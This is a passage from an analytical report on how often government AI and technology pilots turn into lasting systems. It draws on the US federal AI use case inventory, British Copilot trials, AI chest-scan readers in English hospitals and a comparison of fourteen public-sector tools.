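Verify was a single project. A fair test of the heuristic needs a complete list of pilots, including failures, and the United States now has something close to one. An executive order of December 2020 required federal agencies to publish their uses of AI every year, and Congress later put this requirement into law. The agencies' lists include systems still in use, unlike Redden and colleagues' list of 61 cancelled systems.

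### What agencies have to list

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) combines the agencies' lists into one file, the federal use case inventory. Each entry describes one use of AI and gives its stage. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines four stages:

- **Pre-deployment:** the agency is developing or buying the system.
- **Pilot:** the agency has deployed it in a limited test.
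- **Deployed:** the agency has authorised it or is using it in its work.
- **Retired:** the agency listed it the year before and has since stopped developing or using it.

An agency has to list a retired use once and can then leave it out.

The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the inventory, and other agencies leave out their national security systems. They also leave out most basic and applied research, unless it is meant to produce a tool for the agency or affects decisions about individuals. Common commercial products, such as software that drafts documents or transcribes meetings, mostly go in a separate file that records only whether the agency uses them. Most staff chatbots are in that file. The inventory also omits AI projects run through the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team that began work in 2025.

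Agencies must report all other uses, so *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) describes the inventory as close to a census. But compliance has been uneven. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), GAO, Congress's auditor, reported incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 lists it checked for 2022. Two agencies had listed uses that they later decided were not AI.

### The totals for 2024 and 2025

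The 2025 file has 3,611 entries. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* gives these counts, taken from OMB's own file.

| Stage in 2025 | Entries | Share of all entries |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | 1,479 | 41% |
| Pilot | 440 | 12% |
| Deployed | 1,040 | 29% |
| Retired | 314 | 9% |
| Unclassified | 338 | 9% |

ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* gives a total of more than 1,800 uses deployed or in pilots, but the file has 1,480. The higher total may include the 338 unclassified entries, which would bring the file's count to 1,818.

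Sources also disagree about the 2024 total because some agencies filed late. OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) counted 1,757 uses at 37 agencies on 17 December, the day after the deadline. By 23 January 2025, OMB's updated page (2025) had added 240 uses from the Justice Department, 66 from Transportation, 54 from Education and 16 from the credit union regulator, bringing the total to 2,133. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) used the earlier figure and reported growth of 105 percent, but growth from the complete total was 69 percent.

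Even 69 percent overstates how much agencies' use of AI grew. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's use of AI had not changed much (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). NASA had begun listing research and development projects it had previously left out. It had been one of the two agencies with the most entries in 2022, so its inventory had shrunk before it grew again. Without NASA, the government's total rose by 51 percent.

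Some of the growth was real, even if reporting also improved. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that uses of generative AI, which produces text, images or code, rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024 at the 11 agencies it examined.

Of the 3,273 inventory entries that listed a stage in 2025, 59 percent were still in pre-deployment or pilots. In *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, took a similar figure as a sign of rapid growth. But the figure could also mean that most of the pilots had been stuck for years. Telling new pilots from stalled ones requires finding the same project in inventories from two different years.

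### What happened to the pilots of 2024

*Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,332 entries in the 2024 file to entries in the 2025 file. The table covers the 1,298 that were in one of the three active stages in 2024.

| Stage in 2024 | Matched entries | Deployed in 2025 | Retired in 2025 | Other or unclear in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
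| Pre-deployment | 543 | 75 (14%) | 128 (24%) | 340 (63%) |
| Pilot | 171 | 51 (30%) | 29 (17%) | 91 (53%) |
| Deployed | 584 | 450 (77%) | 80 (14%) | 54 (9%) |

After a year, agencies had put 30 percent of the pilots into regular use. If the pilots are treated as independent, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 23 to 37 percent. Of the 91 pilots that were neither deployed nor retired, 62 were still pilots, 21 had moved back to pre-deployment and 8 had no clear stage.

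The 30 percent is close to the US cities' 27 percent adoption rate for nudges, but the city study measured adoption after at least a year or two, and often longer. More of the federal pilots will presumably go into use. Of the 80 that had been deployed or retired within the year, 51 (64 percent) were deployed. If the unfinished pilots eventually divide the same way, nearly two-thirds of federal AI pilots will become working systems. That is probably optimistic, because slower pilots may be less likely to be deployed.

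Working systems also get retired. Agencies retired 14 percent of the deployed systems in one year, and at that rate about 48 percent would still be running after five years:

(1 − 0.137)⁵ ≈ 0.48

The chance that a pilot leads to a system still running five years after deployment would then be about 0.64 × 0.48, or 31 percent. This figure is rough because it rests on a single year, in which a new administration changed the reporting rules and cut the federal workforce.

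The stage labels also changed between the two years. The 2024 file had no stage called "pilot", so Das and colleagues used "implementation and assessment" instead. Some systems at that stage may have been well past a trial and already chosen for adoption, which would make the 30 percent too high. The 21 pilots that apparently went backwards may partly reflect officials reading the new labels differently.

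The inventory also shows little about how AI tools spread, because it does not record whether one agency copied another's tool. Brookings found that large agencies averaged 211 uses each in 2025, compared with five at small agencies.

### Why many entries cannot be followed

Of the 2,133 entries from 2024, 801 (38 percent) had no match. Das and colleagues did not assume that those projects had ended, since an agency might have renamed, merged or split them.

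A permanent identifier for each project would solve most of this problem. The 2024 public file has no identifiers, and 704 entries in the 2025 file lack one. OMB tells agencies never to reuse an identifier but lets them delete the identifier column from their published lists. Das and colleagues therefore had to compare names, descriptions and bureaus. They first linked entries with identical or nearly identical names, then used software to suggest matches among the rest, and one of them reviewed the most likely matches.

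One pair accepted as a match was "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" in 2024 and "Taxpayer 90" in 2025. An agency might well drop the word "prototype" once a tool is working, so matching by name can miss successes. It can also miss a successful pilot of a commercial product if the agency moves it to the separate file of common products, where 37 of 45 agencies listed Microsoft Copilot in 2025.

Other missing entries are probably failed projects. The US Agency for International Development had 137 entries in 2024, and the government dismantled the agency in 2025. Its projects may have dropped out of the inventory without anyone marking them as retired.

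The missing entries make the 30 percent figure uncertain. If Das and colleagues matched pilots at the same rate as other entries, the 2024 file had about 274 pilots. If none of the roughly 100 missing pilots went into use, the rate would be 51 in 274, or 19 percent. The true rate is probably between 19 and 30 percent, unless many successful pilots are missing because agencies renamed them.

Brookings matched more than 1,000 entries in the 2024 and 2025 inventories by agency and name. Of the matched uses that agencies had flagged in 2024 as affecting people's rights or safety, 85 percent kept an equivalent label in 2025. Thirty-two lost it, including nine that the Justice Department used in law enforcement. Agencies can therefore change what they report about a system without changing the system, so small movements between stages are also hard to interpret.

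Following pilots for more than a year is even harder. Only 150 of the 710 entries in the 2023 file could be matched through both later years, so there is no reliable two-year rate.

### Why pilots wait

Brookings also interviewed current and former federal technologists. Several who had turned pilots into larger systems said it had mattered that a supervisor explicitly gave them room to experiment. Others had managers who were interested but had no money to spare. Agencies begin planning a budget a year and a half before the fiscal year starts, so a team whose pilot succeeds may have no funds to continue it. By the time the money arrives, the AI the team tested may be out of date.

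Agencies also seem to find it easier to test their own tools than to put them into service. Among the roughly 1,600 entries that identify the developer, projects not yet deployed were split about evenly between in-house work and contractors, while contractors were involved in 72 percent of deployed projects. Brookings suggests that agencies may lack the staff to turn their own prototypes into working systems, or may have only recently begun to build more of their own tools, which are not finished yet. One year of data isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

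### Retirements at Veterans Affairs

The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals and pays benefits for former members of the military, listed 229 AI uses in 2024. According to MeriTalk, it listed 367 in 2025, of which 138 were deployed, 21 were pilots, 136 were in pre-deployment and 72 were retired. The retired uses must have been on the 2024 list, so 31 percent of the uses on that list (72 of 229) were retired within a year.

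The retirement rate for the whole government was 314 in 2,133, or 15 percent, and 13 percent without Veterans Affairs. FedScoop's figure of roughly 9 percent is the retired share of all 2025 entries, not a retirement rate, because most of those entries were new and could not have been retired yet. That method makes retirement look rare when a list is growing fast. GovCIO Media's *VA Expands AI Footprint With 367 Use Cases Across Enterprise* wrongly describes all 367 uses as active, though 72 had ended.

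Despite the retirements, the number of systems in use at Veterans Affairs rose slightly, from 130 to 138, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA's latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026). Most of the retired projects may never have gone into use, or new systems may have replaced old ones. For instance, if 20 of the 72 retired projects had been in use, 28 others must have gone into use.

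At least one retired project seems never to have gone into use. The department's 2024 list gave the stage of MARS, a tool for spotting reports of computer problems that might endanger patients, as "initiated", and a year later the department had retired it. Across the government, agencies also retired a larger share of pre-deployment projects than of working systems. The 31 percent is therefore the rate at which the department gave up projects of every kind, not the failure rate of working AI.

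The number of retired tools in the Veterans Affairs inventory doesn't measure abandonment, because a similar tool may have replaced a retired one. The inventory doesn't give reasons for retirements, as Military Times noted. A department spokesman told the newspaper that Veterans Affairs discontinues any high-impact use (one that could seriously affect people's rights or safety) that can't meet the rules. But some retirements may be corrections to an untidy list. In September 2025, GAO was still waiting for the department to act on a recommendation to update its inventory.

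New rules can end working systems as well as unfinished ones. Agencies had until April 2026 to make high-impact uses comply with risk rules or end them. In July, the Department of Homeland Security retired four uses. One was Hurricane Score, which helped determine how strict the requirements were for individuals under the department's supervision. The department had reported it as deployed in both 2024 and 2025, which would have suggested that it would stay in use.

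### Europe and Latin America

Databases from other regions differ widely in the share of AI projects that have been implemented. In a European Union collection of nearly 1,500 public-sector AI cases, 58 percent were planned, in a pilot or in development. In a Latin American collection, 70 percent had been implemented. These figures alone do not show that Latin American governments are better at completing AI projects.

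The gap more likely comes from how people collected the cases. If governments or funders register projects at the start, a database will include many that never go into use. Researchers who rely on news reports and official websites will mostly find systems that are already running, because small trials get little attention and cancelled ones get even less.

A collection method that misses unfinished projects could produce the whole gap. Suppose that 100 projects in some region have the European mix, with 58 unfinished and 42 in use. If researchers find all 42 projects in use but only 18 of the unfinished ones, 70 percent of the 60 projects in their database will be in use. The American inventory, where reporting is compulsory, has almost the same share of unfinished projects as the European collection.

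Both percentages describe a collection at one moment, so neither is the chance that a pilot succeeds. Repeating the American calculation elsewhere would require older versions of each list and a way to match entries across versions. Das and colleagues note that two German platforms for such registers don't keep earlier versions of entries or require updates. Canada plans to replace its first federal AI register, published in 2025, by the end of 2026.

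## Office assistants and hospital scan readers: two recent AI rollouts

Staff chatbots spread through government within about two years of their first large trials. In June 2026 the English health service gave one of them, Microsoft 365 Copilot, to 505,000 clinicians and other staff after a trial with 30,000 people, according to Constantin's *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff* (2026). Hospitals in the same health service took far longer to start using AI that checks chest scans for signs of disease, despite central funding and a deadline.

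### The British trials

Copilot is an AI assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft programs. It drafts text, summarises meetings and searches the documents that a user has permission to open. The British government's main trial ran from 30 September to 31 December 2024 and gave licences to 20,000 staff in 12 organisations, including the tax authority (HMRC) and the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the welfare system. None of the 12 had previously tried Copilot with more than 300 people.

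Users reported saving 26 minutes a day on average, according to Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). They picked a range in a survey, from less than five minutes to more than an hour, and the researchers averaged the midpoints. The trial had no comparison group, and only 7,115 of the 20,000 users replied, who were probably keener than the rest. Just 2 percent of them had never used Copilot, whereas about 20 percent of licence holders had not touched it in the previous 30 days. If everyone who did not reply had saved nothing, the average would have been:

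26 × 7,115 / 20,000 ≈ 9 minutes a day

The Department for Work and Pensions ran a longer trial with 3,549 staff. Its report, *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), compared 1,716 users with 2,535 colleagues who had no licence. After adjusting for job, grade and attitudes to AI, it estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. The licences had gone to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, and nobody had measured how long the tasks took beforehand. HMRC allocated 3,000 licences at random. It estimated a saving of about 60 minutes a week after adjusting for uneven use and for bias in who answered the survey, according to Collab365 Spaces' summary, *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*.

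Programmers reported the largest time savings. In a three-month trial that began in July 2024, the government offered more than 50 public bodies 1,900 licences for AI coding assistants, and users estimated saving 56 minutes a day, according to the Government Digital Service's *Why you should use AI coding assistants in the public sector* (2025).

| Trial | Licences | Minutes saved a day | Basis of the estimate |
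|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistants | 1,900 | 56 | Users' own estimates |
| Copilot, 12 organisations | 20,000 | 26 | Users' own estimates |
| Copilot, welfare department | 3,549 | 19 | Users' answers compared with non-users' |
| Copilot, HMRC | 3,000 | About 12 | Random allocation, with users' estimates adjusted for bias |

The Copilot estimates are smaller where the methods are more careful. The trials covered different staff, so method may not be the only reason, but the 26-minute estimate is probably too high. All four figures rely on people's own reports of their time.

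The Department for Business and Trade gave out 1,000 licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot and asked users to keep a diary for a week. It counted a task as extra time if someone had done it only because they had Copilot, or had thrown the result away. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) reports small time savings on most tasks, especially writing, but scheduling meetings and generating images took longer with the tool. Of the users who returned a diary, 72 percent were satisfied. The department found no evidence that the saved time had raised productivity, and colleagues without licences had noticed no improvement. This is weak evidence against a gain, because only 32 percent of users returned a diary and the evaluators interviewed just six people without licences.

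### Rollouts that came before the results

Departments acted before these evaluations were published. In April 2025, the welfare department gave all its staff a free version of Copilot, which cannot search the department's own data. Its trial of the paid version had ended a month earlier, and it published the evaluation nine months later. Managers may have seen early results, but the trial had left out front-line staff, such as those in jobcentres, so it could not show whether the tool would help them.

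HMRC bought 32,000 Microsoft Copilot licences in 2025 and planned to have 50,000 in 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *HMRC rolls out Microsoft Copilot AI*. Staff had to complete 90 minutes of training to get one. Microsoft, the vendor, gives a figure of 28,000 people for the first stage in *How HMRC is building a world-class AI-driven tax system for the UK*. On either figure, the number of users grew from at most 300 to roughly a hundred times as many in little more than a year.

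The Department for Business and Trade took even longer to publish its evaluation of another assistant, Redbox. *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026) came out in September 2026, 18 months after the trial ended. AI assistants change so quickly that staff may no longer be able to get the tool described in a report that old.

The coding trial had a different purpose. Government Digital Service wanted to support adoption across the public sector, and said the results would "serve as the backbone" of other organisations' business cases. A pilot meant to help people justify a purchase is a less demanding test than one run with an open mind, and is more likely to lead to a purchase. The Chinese policy experiments with published rollout timetables were similarly more likely to be rolled out.

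### American agencies

American agencies had hardly begun to use generative AI in 2023. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) says it was the first federal agency to launch a generative AI chatbot for its whole staff, and it has since shared what it learned with 36 departments and agencies. Those agencies could learn from the CDC's trial, as Iowa farmers did from their neighbours. In September 2025 the CDC's parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), made ChatGPT available to every employee (CDO Magazine, *HHS Becomes First Federal Agency to Deploy ChatGPT Enterprise for All Employees*, 2025).

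The broadest claim comes from Eric Ueland, deputy director for management at the White House budget office. According to FedScoop, he told a conference in April 2026 that more than three quarters of the agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act had each given at least 10,000 employees a major chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini, in 2025. The act covers 24 agencies, but six of them, including the National Science Foundation and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, had fewer than 10,000 employees each, so at most three quarters could have reached that mark. Ueland may have been speaking loosely or counting contractors. Most of the large agencies had evidently still made a chatbot widely available, which is very fast for a product that hardly any of them offered in 2023.

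Price helps explain the speed. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, made deals in 2025 that offered ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for $1 or less per agency, according to FedScoop (2026). A GSA official said agencies had wanted to try the technology before committing to a lengthy purchase, so the deals were in effect a government-wide trial. GSA says its AI agreements expanded access to about 3.5 million federal employees.

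The near-free offers were due to expire in September 2026. A new 27-month agreement for ChatGPT, due to start on 1 October, charges agencies for what they use, at a 50 percent discount and with no minimum order. For agencies that gave everyone a chatbot when it cost a dollar, spending should now be a better guide to how much they depend on chatbots than the number of people with access.

### Licences and use

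An organisation may buy a tool or get it for free, but many licence holders never use it. *Government coders using AI to each save 28 days a year* reports that government programmers redeemed 1,273 of the 1,900 coding licences, or 67 percent. The rest went unused, even though participants had asked to join the trial or worked for organisations that had. Among those who used the assistants, 58 percent said they would rather not go back to working without them. They used only 15 percent of the generated code without editing it.

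The cross-government Copilot trial had an adoption rate of around 80 percent, but Government Digital Service counted anyone who had used the tool at least once in the previous 30 days. By the same measure, use reached 71 percent in Teams at its peak, but only 24 percent in PowerPoint and 23 percent in Excel. Use in Outlook fell from its peak before the trial ended. The organisers had told users that access would stop after three months, which may have discouraged some from learning to use Copilot.

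GSA gave its own staff a chatbot in March 2025. Its evaluation, based on user logs, found that only 35 percent of employees used it even once in the first five weeks. The Australian Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative AI (Copilot) in The Treasury* reports that almost everyone in the trial used the tool at some point, but only 22 percent used it at least four or five times a week. If use in the English health service fell between GSA's 35 percent and the British trial's 80 percent, between 177,000 and 404,000 of its 505,000 licence holders would open Copilot in a typical month. These estimates differ by 227,000 people, although the number of licences is the same.

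People who do not use the tools often have reasons that more licences would not address. In HMRC's trial, 46 percent of non-users cited worries about security and data privacy. Some staff at the trade department avoided Copilot because of its environmental impact or because their managers were hesitant. Users also found Copilot less helpful for complex work. Policy officials in the cross-government trial, for example, said it handled nuance poorly.

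### Chest scans in English hospitals

In June 2023, the British government announced a £21 million fund for AI tools that read chest scans, according to a research protocol, *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics*. The money went to 12 regional imaging networks covering 66 of England's 124 acute hospital trusts, the organisations that run general hospitals. The average was about £318,000 per trust. The tools examine X-rays or more detailed CT scans, mark possible signs of disease and move urgent cases up the queue.

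Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues followed the programme between March and September 2024 for their paper *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (2025). They interviewed 51 people, watched 57 meetings and other activities, and read 166 documents.

| Step | Planned | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sign contracts | November 2023 | March, May and September 2024 in the three networks studied most closely |
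| Start clinical use | December 2023 | May 2024 at the first sites |
| Trusts using a tool | 66 | 24 by November 2024 and 43 by June 2025 |

In June 2025, 18 months after the planned start, 23 of the 66 trusts (35 percent) were still not using the tools. Nineteen trusts had started between November and June, and at that pace the rest would have needed until early 2026. The programme was slow, but two-thirds of the funded trusts had put a tool into clinical use, while only 30 percent of the American federal pilots were in regular use a year later. The hospitals had an advantage, however, because the government had already decided to pay for the tools.

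The study may understate the difficulties. Two of the 12 networks declined to take part, one of them because it was having extensive problems. So few hospitals had started using the tools when the fieldwork ended that Ramsay and colleagues could not study whether the tools helped patients or saved doctors' time.

### What delayed the hospitals

Buying the tools took much longer than planned. Each network assembled a panel of doctors, technical staff and other specialists, who scored an average of 6.6 bids. Some panel members doubted that they knew enough about AI to tell the bids apart, and some found the paperwork too long and technical. Some losing companies then alleged bias, and some brought legal challenges, which hospital staff had rarely dealt with before.

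The networks also had no authority to sign contracts for their hospitals. Some chose a lead trust to sign for the others. In others, each trust signed its own contract, which added several weeks. Only 2 of the 16 companies that bid to the ten networks won any contracts. Each network had to use a single tool, so a hospital whose doctors already knew one company's product could end up with another's. An earlier local trial was therefore a poor guide to which product a hospital would adopt.

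Technical staff then had to connect the tool to each trust's systems for storing scans and managing reports. Most networks had to repeat that work at each hospital because the trusts had bought different systems. One network avoided this because it had already standardised its systems. Another used the programme to move all its trusts to a common system, which delayed this tool but may make future ones easier to install.

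Every trust also had its own forms and committees for approving data use and patient safety, and many would not accept paperwork in another trust's format. Some committees did not meet often, so a project could wait weeks for a signature. Trusts with a dedicated project manager coped better. Elsewhere, healthcare staff did this work on top of their usual jobs, partly during the busy winter. Trusts had to supply baseline data on their services to receive the money, and seven of the ten networks found that difficult.

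These delays had little to do with whether the software could read a scan. *Lessons learned from a multi-centre implementation of an artificial intelligence algorithm*, which describes software for finding spinal fractures, notes that most research on such tools covers their clinical performance and little covers obstacles in computing and data governance. A successful pilot that tests only accuracy could therefore give a forecaster almost no idea how long a rollout will take.

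### Why Copilot was easier to add

Organisations that used Microsoft's office software already had most of what Copilot needed, including staff accounts, documents in Microsoft's storage and access rules that Copilot followed. HMRC could buy licences for tens of thousands of people in a single decision. By contrast, introducing the scan readers took dozens of separate technical projects and safety approvals. Similarly, in the American city trials, changes to existing messages lasted far more often than new messages did.

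Officials could also choose whether to use Copilot. An official could summarise one meeting with it and the next by hand without affecting anyone else. A scan reader that reorders the queue changes the work of every doctor who reports scans, so hospitals had to rewrite their procedures and train staff before they could switch it on. Many also ran the tool in the background first, without letting it affect care.

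A colleague can correct a poor email draft, but a missed tumour could kill the patient, and some senior doctors wanted to know who would be accountable if that happened. Hospitals therefore required a person to assess each scan before looking at the AI's reading. This rule makes the tool safer but limits the time it can save, because the doctor still has to read the whole scan. Any quick gains would have to come from the AI sorting the queue or catching something the doctor missed.

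Money seems to explain less of the difference. The hospitals had a government grant, and British departments paid for many of their Copilot licences.

Part of the gap comes from how adoption is counted. Ramsay and colleagues counted a trust only when its tool was operating in clinical services, whereas the 505,000 figure for Copilot is the number of staff with access. The scan readers would have seemed to spread faster if hospitals had counted as adopters once they signed a contract, and Copilot would have seemed to spread more slowly if the health service had counted only staff who used it every day.

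### Chatbots for the public and other pilots that ended

Governments have been slower to offer chatbots to the public. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant for its main website, was still in testing in March 2026. In one recent test, 641 people used it in an app and asked 2,670 questions over four weeks, about one each per week, according to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026). Before that, the team had scored 419 conversations from a web pilot by hand. Someone asking how to claim a benefit is less likely to spot a wrong answer than an official using Copilot.

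In October 2023, New York City launched a pilot chatbot to advise business owners about local rules. The following March, The Markup reported that the chatbot was telling people to break the law, for example by saying that employers could take a share of workers' tips. The city added stronger warnings and kept it online until early 2026, when a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, facing a budget gap, said he would shut it down. By then the errors had been public for nearly two years, so poor results alone did not end the pilot.

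The Guardian reported in January 2025 that Britain's welfare department had shut down or abandoned at least half a dozen of its own AI prototypes. They included A-cubed, meant to help staff steer jobseekers into work, and Aigent, meant to speed up disability payments. Officials described frustrations and false starts, and said it was hard to make such systems reliable and ready for use at scale. Three months later the department gave every employee the free version of Copilot. A prediction based on its 2024 pilots that staff would use AI would have been right, but the department dropped the tools built for its own work.

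### The removal of Anthropic's products

An agency can also lose a tool that its staff like. In August 2025 the General Services Administration announced a deal offering Anthropic's AI model Claude to all three branches of the federal government for $1 (GSA, 2025). Claude appeared 25 times in that year's inventory, mostly at the State Department and the health department, while versions of Microsoft's Copilot appeared in 102 uses.

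Anthropic and the Pentagon then fell out over the company's refusal to let the military use its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Government Executive reports that the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to end their contracts with Anthropic and stop using its software. The order applied even to civilian agencies that had no part in the dispute. No trial of Claude at the State Department could have predicted the order.

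The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision by two votes to one on 25 September 2026 (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August a federal court in California had ruled that a similar designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech (law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026).

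Agencies that moved their staff from Claude to ChatGPT or Copilot kept using chatbots but changed supplier, as some cities did when they left Flock. The 2025 trials were therefore a good sign that federal employees would have an AI assistant in 2026, but a poor guide to which one they would have.

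## What separated the tools that spread from those that did not

Federal agencies lost access to Claude but kept using chatbots. The heuristic's accuracy depends partly on whether it is used to predict the spread of one product or of a kind of tool.

The table compares 14 tools. A tool "spread" if, within ten years of its first pilot, at least five public bodies or the whole of a national agency used it in their regular work. It is "in use today" if that was still true at the latest count. Five bodies is a low threshold, far fewer than half of those eligible. A blank cell means that nobody has published a usable figure.

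| Tool | First pilot | Years to 10% of bodies | Years to 50% | Latest breadth | Depth of use | Abandonment | Spread in ten years? | In use today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Websites, US local governments | About 1995 | 1 | 3 | 97% (2011) | Over half mainly one-way (2011) | | Yes | Yes |
| Online tax payment, US local governments | By 2000 | About 5 | More than 11 | 72% of large ones (2017) | 6.6% of residents (2004) | | Yes | Yes |
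| Body cameras, US police | 2012 | 2 at most | 5–6 | 80–90% (2025) | Most officers wear one, but little video is reviewed | Some small towns | Yes | Yes |
| Plate readers, US police | Late 1990s | | | 20% of sheriffs' offices (2020) | | 214 places dropped or paused Flock | Yes | Yes |
| FaceIt live facial recognition | 1998 | | | One US city (2003) | No arrests in Tampa | Tampa, 2003 | No | No |
| Live facial recognition, England and Wales | 2016 | 9 at most | | 30% of forces (2026) | Mostly van deployments | | Yes | Yes |
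| PredPol crime forecasts, US police | 2011 | | | None | Plainfield's officers ignored it | Company closed, 2023 | Yes | No |
| Public Safety Assessment, US courts | 2013 | About 12 | | 11% of counties (2026) | Little lasting change in Kentucky | Some early users, uncounted | Yes | Yes |
| Robodebt, Australia | 2015 | | | None | Wrongly took money from 381,000 people | Stopped, 2019 | Yes | No |
| SyRI, Netherlands | 2008 | | | None | About one project a year from 2015 | Court ruling, 2020 | Yes | No |
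| Child-protection scores, US | 2016 | | | Several states and counties (2024) | Rarely change decisions | Oregon, 2022 | Yes | Yes |
| GOV.UK Verify | 2014 | | | None | Under two transactions per user | Replaced, 2023 | Yes | No |
| Staff chatbots, US federal agencies | About 2023 | 2 at most | 2 at most | 82% listed Copilot (2025) | 35% of one agency's staff in five weeks | Claude, by order | Yes | Yes |
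| AI scan readers, English hospitals | 2024 | Under 1 | | 35% of trusts (2025) | | | Yes | Yes |

The earliest pilots are undocumented, so the count of years starts in 2000 for online tax payment and with the first hospitals in the national programme for scan readers.

### How the score changes

The heuristic was right about whether a tool would spread at all within ten years in 13 of 14 cases (93 percent), and about whether public bodies still use it in 9 (64 percent). Only 3 of the 14 tools (21 percent) have reached half of eligible bodies within ten years: websites, body cameras and staff chatbots. Scan readers still have time to reach that level, and Robodebt never had more than one eligible body.

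PredPol, Robodebt, SyRI and Verify account for the drop from 13 to 9. All four were named products or schemes. Of the six in the table, only the Public Safety Assessment is still in use, whereas all eight broader kinds of tool are. This is partly a matter of labelling, because a kind of tool survives as long as any version of it does. A forecaster who predicts the success of body cameras is therefore more likely to be right than one who predicts the success of a particular company's camera. Counting One Login as a continuation of Verify, and other companies' patrol forecasts as a continuation of PredPol, would raise the second score from 9 to 11.

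### Why 14 famous cases are not a base rate

These 14 tools left records because they spread, failed publicly or ended up in court. Governments also tried New York's business chatbot, at least six prototypes that Britain's welfare department dropped, and an Oregon algorithm for returning foster children to their homes. Adding those eight as failures changes the first score to 13 of 22 (59 percent) and the second to 9 of 22 (41 percent), so the heuristic would then fail the second test.

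Adding 13 forgotten failures to the original 14 cases would push even the first score below half. American federal agencies retired 29 pilots between their 2024 and 2025 inventories. Research on how laws spread has a similar weakness, since most of it has studied policies after the event, according to *Predicting the outcomes of policy diffusion from U.S. states to federal law* (2018).

### Eighteen police technologies in one survey

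A better check is a survey that asks the same agencies about many technologies at once. *Research on the Impact of Technology on Policing Strategy* (Strom, 2016) reports a 2014 survey sent to more than 1,200 American police agencies, of which 776 replied. It covered 18 main technologies, chosen with help from a panel of experts. After the replies were weighted to match the national mix of agencies, only three of the 18 technologies were in use at half or more of agencies: car cameras, shared databases and social media. Ten had reached between 10 and 39 percent, and five were below 10 percent.

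Ten of the 18 technologies had reached half of the agencies with at least 250 officers. These agencies make up only 4 percent of the total but run many of the best-known trials, so someone who watched only them would have thought that most police technology spreads widely. The 18 technologies also differed in age, and the panel presumably favoured important ones, so 3 in 18 is not a base rate for pilots either.

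The survey also asked what agencies planned to buy within two years. The table shows some of the answers beside Brooks's figures for sheriffs' offices in 2020.

| Technology | All agencies, 2014 | Planned within two years | Sheriffs' offices, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body cameras | 33% | 15% | 65% |
| Predictive software | 4% | 15% | 12% |
| Drones | 0% | 7% | 29% |
| Plate readers | 20% | | 20% |
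| Gunshot detection | 1% | | 4% |

Agencies were equally keen on body cameras and predictive software. If they had all carried out their plans, 48 percent would have had cameras by 2016 and 19 percent would have had predictive software. In a federal count that year, 47 percent had cameras. In 2020, only 12 percent of sheriffs' offices used predictive policing, even though Brooks counted any office that used data for that purpose. Drones spread more widely than either the pilots or the plans suggested. These comparisons are rough because the figures for plans overrepresent larger agencies and the 2020 figures exclude city police.

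### Seven possible predictors

Outside funding can greatly speed adoption. Only 11 percent of American state police agencies had car cameras before federal grants for them began in 2000, and nearly three-quarters had them by 2004, according to Strom. British forces also took up live facial recognition faster once the Home Office paid for vans. But most American agencies with body cameras bought them without a grant, so outside funding is not necessary.

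Tools also spread more easily when they fit existing work. CompStat, a way of managing police through regular meetings about crime statistics, spread widely because it suited how departments already operated, according to research that Nix and colleagues cite. DellaVigna and colleagues cite a study of 41 trials funded by the American aid agency, 24 percent of which led to programmes that reached more than a million people. Those that used existing distribution channels were more likely to grow. Live facial recognition, however, spread even though it needed vans, watchlists and officers waiting nearby.

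Whether a tool spreads probably depends on its cost after savings. Running costs seemed decisive in Clarksville, Indiana, where a new storage rule ended a working camera programme. But the free Public Safety Assessment has spread far less than expensive cameras have. Nix and colleagues cite an estimate that cameras saved the Las Vegas police $4 million a year, mostly by reducing the time spent investigating complaints.

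A triggering event explains when police adopted body cameras better than any trial does. But local government websites spread faster with no comparable event, and an event can also work against a tool. The protests after George Floyd's death sped up camera purchases, but they also led Santa Cruz to ban predictive policing. Schuck, in *Prevalence and Predictors of Surveillance Cameras in Law Enforcement*, used data from more than 2,500 agencies and found that stakeholders inside and outside the agency had the most influence on adoption. An event probably matters because it changes what those stakeholders want.

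Legal clearance seems to affect whether a tool survives more than whether it spreads. Robodebt reached the whole country without a lawful basis and then ended because it lacked one. Virginia gave police legal permission to use facial recognition, but hardly any departments adopted it. SyRI ended even though a specific law authorized it.

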